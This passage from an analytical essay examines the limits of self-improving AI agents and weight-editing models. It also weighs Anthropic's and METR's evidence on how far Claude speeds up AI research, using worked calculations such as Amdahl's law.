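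Searches like those of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and SICA have such limits, so the impossibility theorem can't explain why their gains level off. The positive theorem doesn't fully describe them either, because it assumes that the search can calculate each candidate's score exactly, while a language-model agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Moser and colleagues extend their proof to agents in a random environment, but only if the search can calculate all the probabilities, which real searches can only estimate.

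Chen and colleagues describe another such limit in their survey, where a system that revises itself a finite number of times stays within its current class of computable problems. This limit is very loose for a coding agent, because an ordinary programming language can already express anything a computer can calculate. The result rules out a jump to solving uncomputable problems, which no coding benchmark requires.

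### Accepted updates that lower true performance

Even a perfect search for a higher measured score can make an agent worse. Moser and colleagues prove this with a simple construction, shown here for 10 tasks. The benchmark counts only the tasks the agent solves within the time limit, while the true score counts every task it eventually solves.

At stage i, the agent solves i tasks quickly, solves 10 − 2i correctly but too slowly for the benchmark, and fails the remaining i.

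| Stage i | Fast successes (measured score) | Slow successes | Failures | True successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one slow task and causes another to fail. From stage 1 to stage 5, the measured score rises from 1 to 5 while the number of true successes falls from 9 to 5. A gate that compares measured scores without error accepts every update, so this decline can happen without cheating by the agent or chance.

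This differs from overfitting, which tests on unseen tasks can reveal. If new tasks had the same mix of fast and slow solutions, a held-out test with the same time limit would show the same misleading rise. Running the final agent again wouldn't reveal the problem either. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically testing with a longer time limit, which would count the slow successes too. With a long enough limit, the agent at stage 0 would score 10 and the agent at stage 5 would score 5.

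The proof shows that such a sequence of updates can exist, but not that language models tend to produce one. Still, the conditions for it are common. SICA stopped its agents after five minutes and rewarded speed. Its published scores don't show whether any edit broke solutions that took longer. In DGM's SWE-bench run, a typical edit broke almost as many tasks as it repaired. The tests could detect those losses, but edits may do similar damage to work that the tests don't cover.

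Whether the loss matters depends on how people use the agent. If they need an answer within five minutes, a correct answer after an hour is useless, and the measured score is the right one. If they can leave the agent running overnight, the agent is twice as good at stage 0 as at stage 5.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a different kind of limit, based on an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann. He thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build others at least as complex. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest that self-improvement has a similar "introspection threshold". To keep improving without human help, a system would need a model of itself good enough to find its own faults and predict the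 effects of its own edits.

In their formal version, a program produces its successor in three steps:

next program = modify(evaluate(simulate own code for T steps))

They prove that such a program can exist, again using Kleene's recursion theorem. They also prove two results about what it can do and what it needs:

- It can reach any possible source code through a finite sequence of edits, including changes to the code that makes the edits.
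- A self-contained program that can make any chosen edit to any part of itself must contain a full description of itself and a way to read that description.

Neither theorem shows that the program gets better. The proof that it can reach any source code uses a procedure that accepts every change and tries all possible texts in order of length. With an alphabet of 100 characters, the procedure would try about 10¹⁹⁹⁸ shorter texts before reaching the first one with 1,000 characters. The proof establishes that every part of the program can be edited, but the procedure isn't a practical way to improve it.

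The theorem about self-description concerns a program's access to its code, not its foresight. It assumes that the program doesn't receive its code from outside, but a coding agent can read its scaffold from a folder. Zhang and colleagues accept that such an agent needs no built-in self-description, but they don't regard it as fully autonomous. They add that a complete self-description would also have to cover the model's weights. This requirement follows from their definition of complete self-modification, but it doesn't prove that an agent that edits only its scaffold must soon stop improving.

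Zhang and colleagues label the threshold a conjecture. Their own account of von Neumann's work gives a good reason to doubt that improvement needs foresight. They describe how random mutations in self-reproducing machines, followed by selection, can lead to more sophisticated machines, even though none of the machines predicts what a mutation will do.

Evidence is mixed on how well current models can introspect. Zhang and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues, who found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model did after training on that behaviour. They also cite Song and colleagues, who compared 21 models and found no evidence that a model has special access to its own knowledge of language. Neither study tested whether a model can predict the effect of an edit to its scaffold.

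Agentic Harness Engineering provides a more direct test. Its editor was poor at predicting which tasks its edits would repair or break, but the score on the selection tasks rose anyway. Some of that gain may not carry over to new tasks, but the run shows that a search can make progress even when the editor predicts poorly, because tests can filter out bad edits.

Better prediction would still make the search cheaper. Testing one DGM agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. If better prediction raised the share of edits that help from one in ten to one in two, the search would have to test about two children per improvement instead of ten, and the testing cost would fall from about $3,500 to $700. On this view, a team that predicts edits better can afford more improvements, and there need not be a sharp threshold.

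### Do present systems consistently saturate?

Zhang and colleagues support their conjecture with the claim that "current self-improvement consistently saturates", often within a few iterations. Much of their evidence comes from models that revise a single answer and carry nothing over to the next task. They also cite model collapse, in which models get worse after training on text that earlier models produced. A frozen model can't collapse this way because it receives no further training.

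Several longer runs don't fit the claim that gains end after a few iterations. In the main AIDE² run, Srikanth and colleagues accepted a new version as late as step 85 of 99, and DGM reached its best SWE-bench score in the last 24 of its 80 rounds. Neither system had the complete self-model that the conjecture requires.

These runs don't show that improvement can continue indefinitely, though. The other AIDE² runs accepted fewer new versions, and even the main run brought little improvement on external benchmarks in its second half. It would be fairer to say that improvement usually slows down, sometimes after dozens of rounds, than that it "consistently saturates".

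These systems relied on outside scores, so they were not improving by themselves. Defenders of the threshold could make this point in reply, but it makes the conjecture harder to test. Zhang and colleagues give no scale for measuring introspection, so it's unclear how anyone would recognise a system just below or above the threshold.

A flattening curve also can't show that a system lacks introspection, because gains on a score that can't exceed 1 must eventually shrink for every system, including one with perfect knowledge of itself.

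A better test would give editors the same starting agent and budget but vary how accurately they predict the effects of their edits. If the more accurate editors kept finding gains on held-out tasks long after the others had stopped, prediction accuracy would seem to limit how far self-improvement can go. If they only reached the same level sooner, it would seem to affect only the speed of improvement.

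### Models that change their own weights

All the arguments about V\*(W) assume frozen weights, but some systems already change their own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model with 27 billion parameters that edits its own weights without any training. It receives its weights and graded answers, and it can run itself to test a change. When the researchers damaged a copy so badly that it solved almost nothing, the model restored it to over 80% of its original accuracy on image tasks it had not seen.

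The repaired copy was still less accurate than the undamaged model, so repairing damage doesn't by itself raise the original ceiling. But the largest model in one family also improved itself, while the smaller ones made no edits or broke themselves. When a model can modify itself this way, V\*(W) is no longer a fixed limit, because W can change from one round to the next.

Changing the weights has its own limits. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite SEAL, a system in which a model writes the data for its own further training. SEAL got worse at earlier tasks as its updates accumulated. A system like this could exceed the ceiling set by its original weights and still level off if each update damages about as much as it improves.

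## Reports from AI companies, where the model changes too

When an agent with a frozen model stops improving, that shows at most that it has run out of improvements that model can find and use. Replacing the model moves that limit and sometimes improves the agent more than a long search does, as it did for the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent on Polyglot. If agents also help build the next model, a plateau in the scaffold may last only until that model arrives.

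Whether such a loop speeds up depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose the first new model takes ten months to build, and each model makes its developers 25% faster than the previous one did. If each new model needs 10% more work than the last, the next two take 8.8 and 7.7 months. If each needs 40% more work, they take 11.2 and 12.5 months, even though the developers keep getting faster.

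### Agents that train another model

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that trains a model without human help during the run. The model is a 30-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron, and the goal was a high score in a public logic-puzzle competition. In each of four rounds, eight coding agents worked in parallel. One reran the standard training recipe to measure how much scores vary by chance. The others each tried a different kind of change to the data or settings, launched the training jobs, fixed crashes and tested the results. Another agent then read everything and rewrote the plan for the next round.

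| Round | Main approach | Internal score | Leaderboard score | Leaderboard gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recipe written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 | – |
| 1 | Better basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| 2 | Combining improvements, checking for noise | 0.84 | 0.84 | +0.02 |
| 3 | Fitting the weakest type of puzzle | 0.93 | 0.85 | +0.01 |
| 4 | Rebalancing the types of puzzle | 0.89 | 0.86 | +0.01 |

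The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000. The gains seem to shrink, but the scores are rounded to two decimals, so a gain of 0.01 could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 0.02. Shi and colleagues call the leaderboard score held-out, but the planning agent saw the leaderboard after every round and was told to treat it as decisive, so in practice the leaderboard puzzles were selection tasks. The team ran the campaign only once.

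In round 3, the agents raised the internal score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely changed. When they gave those puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The planning agent then asked for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery that goes beyond optimisation. People had made it easier by instructing the agent, in its fixed instructions, to track the gap between the two scores. Still, the agents noticed the overfitting and changed course on their own, which many of the scaffold searches did not do.

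However, the trained model never became one of the agents doing the training, and every round started again from the same human-checked code and base model. The agents carried over only a written plan, which listed the settings that had worked and the approaches that hadn't. An earlier design, in which specialised agents built on each other's unfinished work, had failed. Shi and colleagues think this happened because unnoticed random differences built up along with the intended changes. A scaffold search has a similar problem when it builds on a version that scored well by luck.

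### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to building new models. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

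AI development involves more than writing code, and in September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, based on internal records such as Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

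By this definition, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude worked under close direction for most of it. None of the measured work reached AL5, where an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

The 26% is a share of work, not of progress. Suppose a company's staff do 100 units of work, and Claude adds 35 units of useful but minor work that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude then leads 35 of 135 units, or 26%, without having taken over any of the original work. Anthropic reports work of this kind. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

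### Choosing what to try and judging the results

According to Anthropic, people are still better than models at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. A system that trains its own successors would need all of these skills. In a scaffold search, quick tests can filter out bad edits, but when each test is a long training run, a poor choice wastes much more time and compute.

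Claude is already very good at pursuing a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is close to a swap test, because each model starts from the same code, and it is strong evidence that later models are better at this kind of improvement. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it doesn't represent a speedup in real training.

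Another experiment left more of the decisions to the agents. They looked for ways to have a weak model supervise a stronger one, and were scored on how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. If the researchers worked ordinary weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours, so the comparison isn't equal. People also chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

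Anthropic tested research judgment more directly with records of real sessions. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of comparisons.

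If both figures held for the same model, it would do better than the researcher on average only where more than about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours:

0.64x + 0.20(1 − x) > 0.50, so x > 0.68

This rough calculation assumes that the two sets represent all decisions, which they may not. The rise from 51% to 64% probably reflects better judgment, since both models were tested on the same moments. But a model can get better at correcting poor choices and still be a bad replacement for someone who usually chooses well.

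### METR's assessment

All of these figures come from the company itself. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment and that METR doesn't accept payment for evaluations. METR did receive free use of Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

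The main measurement uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks, including results for unreleased Anthropic models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the findings (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

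The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

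METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If this means 80% of the extra speed, and Anthropic is working at 1.9 times its old pace, AI adds about 0.7 (0.8 × 0.9), and the company would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. If the true speed is 1.3 times the old one, AI adds only about 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3). METR was also told that AI helped mainly by assisting people and less by working alone.

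Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

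METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private data and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic's staff report productivity gains far larger than METR's estimate of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls and interviews in which users of the best internal model said that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. In an earlier poll of 130 research staff, the median answer for Mythos Preview was 4 times.

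Such answers are weak evidence. Anthropic itself expected the true gain to be somewhat below 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company to say what the question was and how long people spent answering it. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little information about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

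But even an accurate 12 could go with a doubling in the speed of progress. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, from computing. With s = 12 and f = 55%, the result is about 2. Making the AI infinitely fast at the same 55% would raise it only to 2.2, while extending the 12-fold speedup to 80% of the work would raise it to 3.75. So the next large gain would have to come mostly from AI taking over more kinds of work. Anthropic has already met such a limit, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude now writes it.

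### Will the acceleration continue?

Anthropic argues that great new ideas are years apart and that most progress in AI comes from trying something at a larger scale, finding what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work, and Anthropic thinks this alone implies compounding acceleration. Amdahl's law supports only part of this argument. If setting the direction takes 5% of the work and people keep doing it at the same speed, progress can become at most 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous change, but going beyond it would require AI to help set the direction too.

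METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Mowshowitz takes this as a serious warning and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. However, METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Extrapolating the share of work that Claude leads is also a poor guide to speed, because that share can't exceed 100% and the last tasks to be automated may be the ones that matter most.

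The case for a slowdown rests partly on those last tasks. Judgment about research may not improve with more data and computing power as coding has, and the supply of chips and electricity may not keep up. Anthropic considers a slowdown possible but unlikely, because none of the abilities it measures has begun to level off. This is a fair reason to expect more progress soon, but it is weaker evidence about abilities that are hard to measure. The 20% result on strong human decisions suggests that one of these abilities still needs to improve a lot.

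A deeper problem is that all the company figures are observational. Better models, more computing power, more staff and new human ideas arrived together, and there is no way to observe how the past year at Anthropic would have gone without Claude. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. A better model would score higher on benchmarks and staff would give it more work, so benchmark scores and the amount of delegated work would rise together even if that work contributed nothing to the next model.

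Outsiders depend on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It recommends collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones.

Better indicators would still not establish cause. To test for it, a company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with its newest model and teams with a year-old one, give both groups the same computing power, and compare how much each project improves the next model. If the newest model doubles the pace of research, the test would slow the company's progress substantially, because half of the teams would have to work without that model for months.
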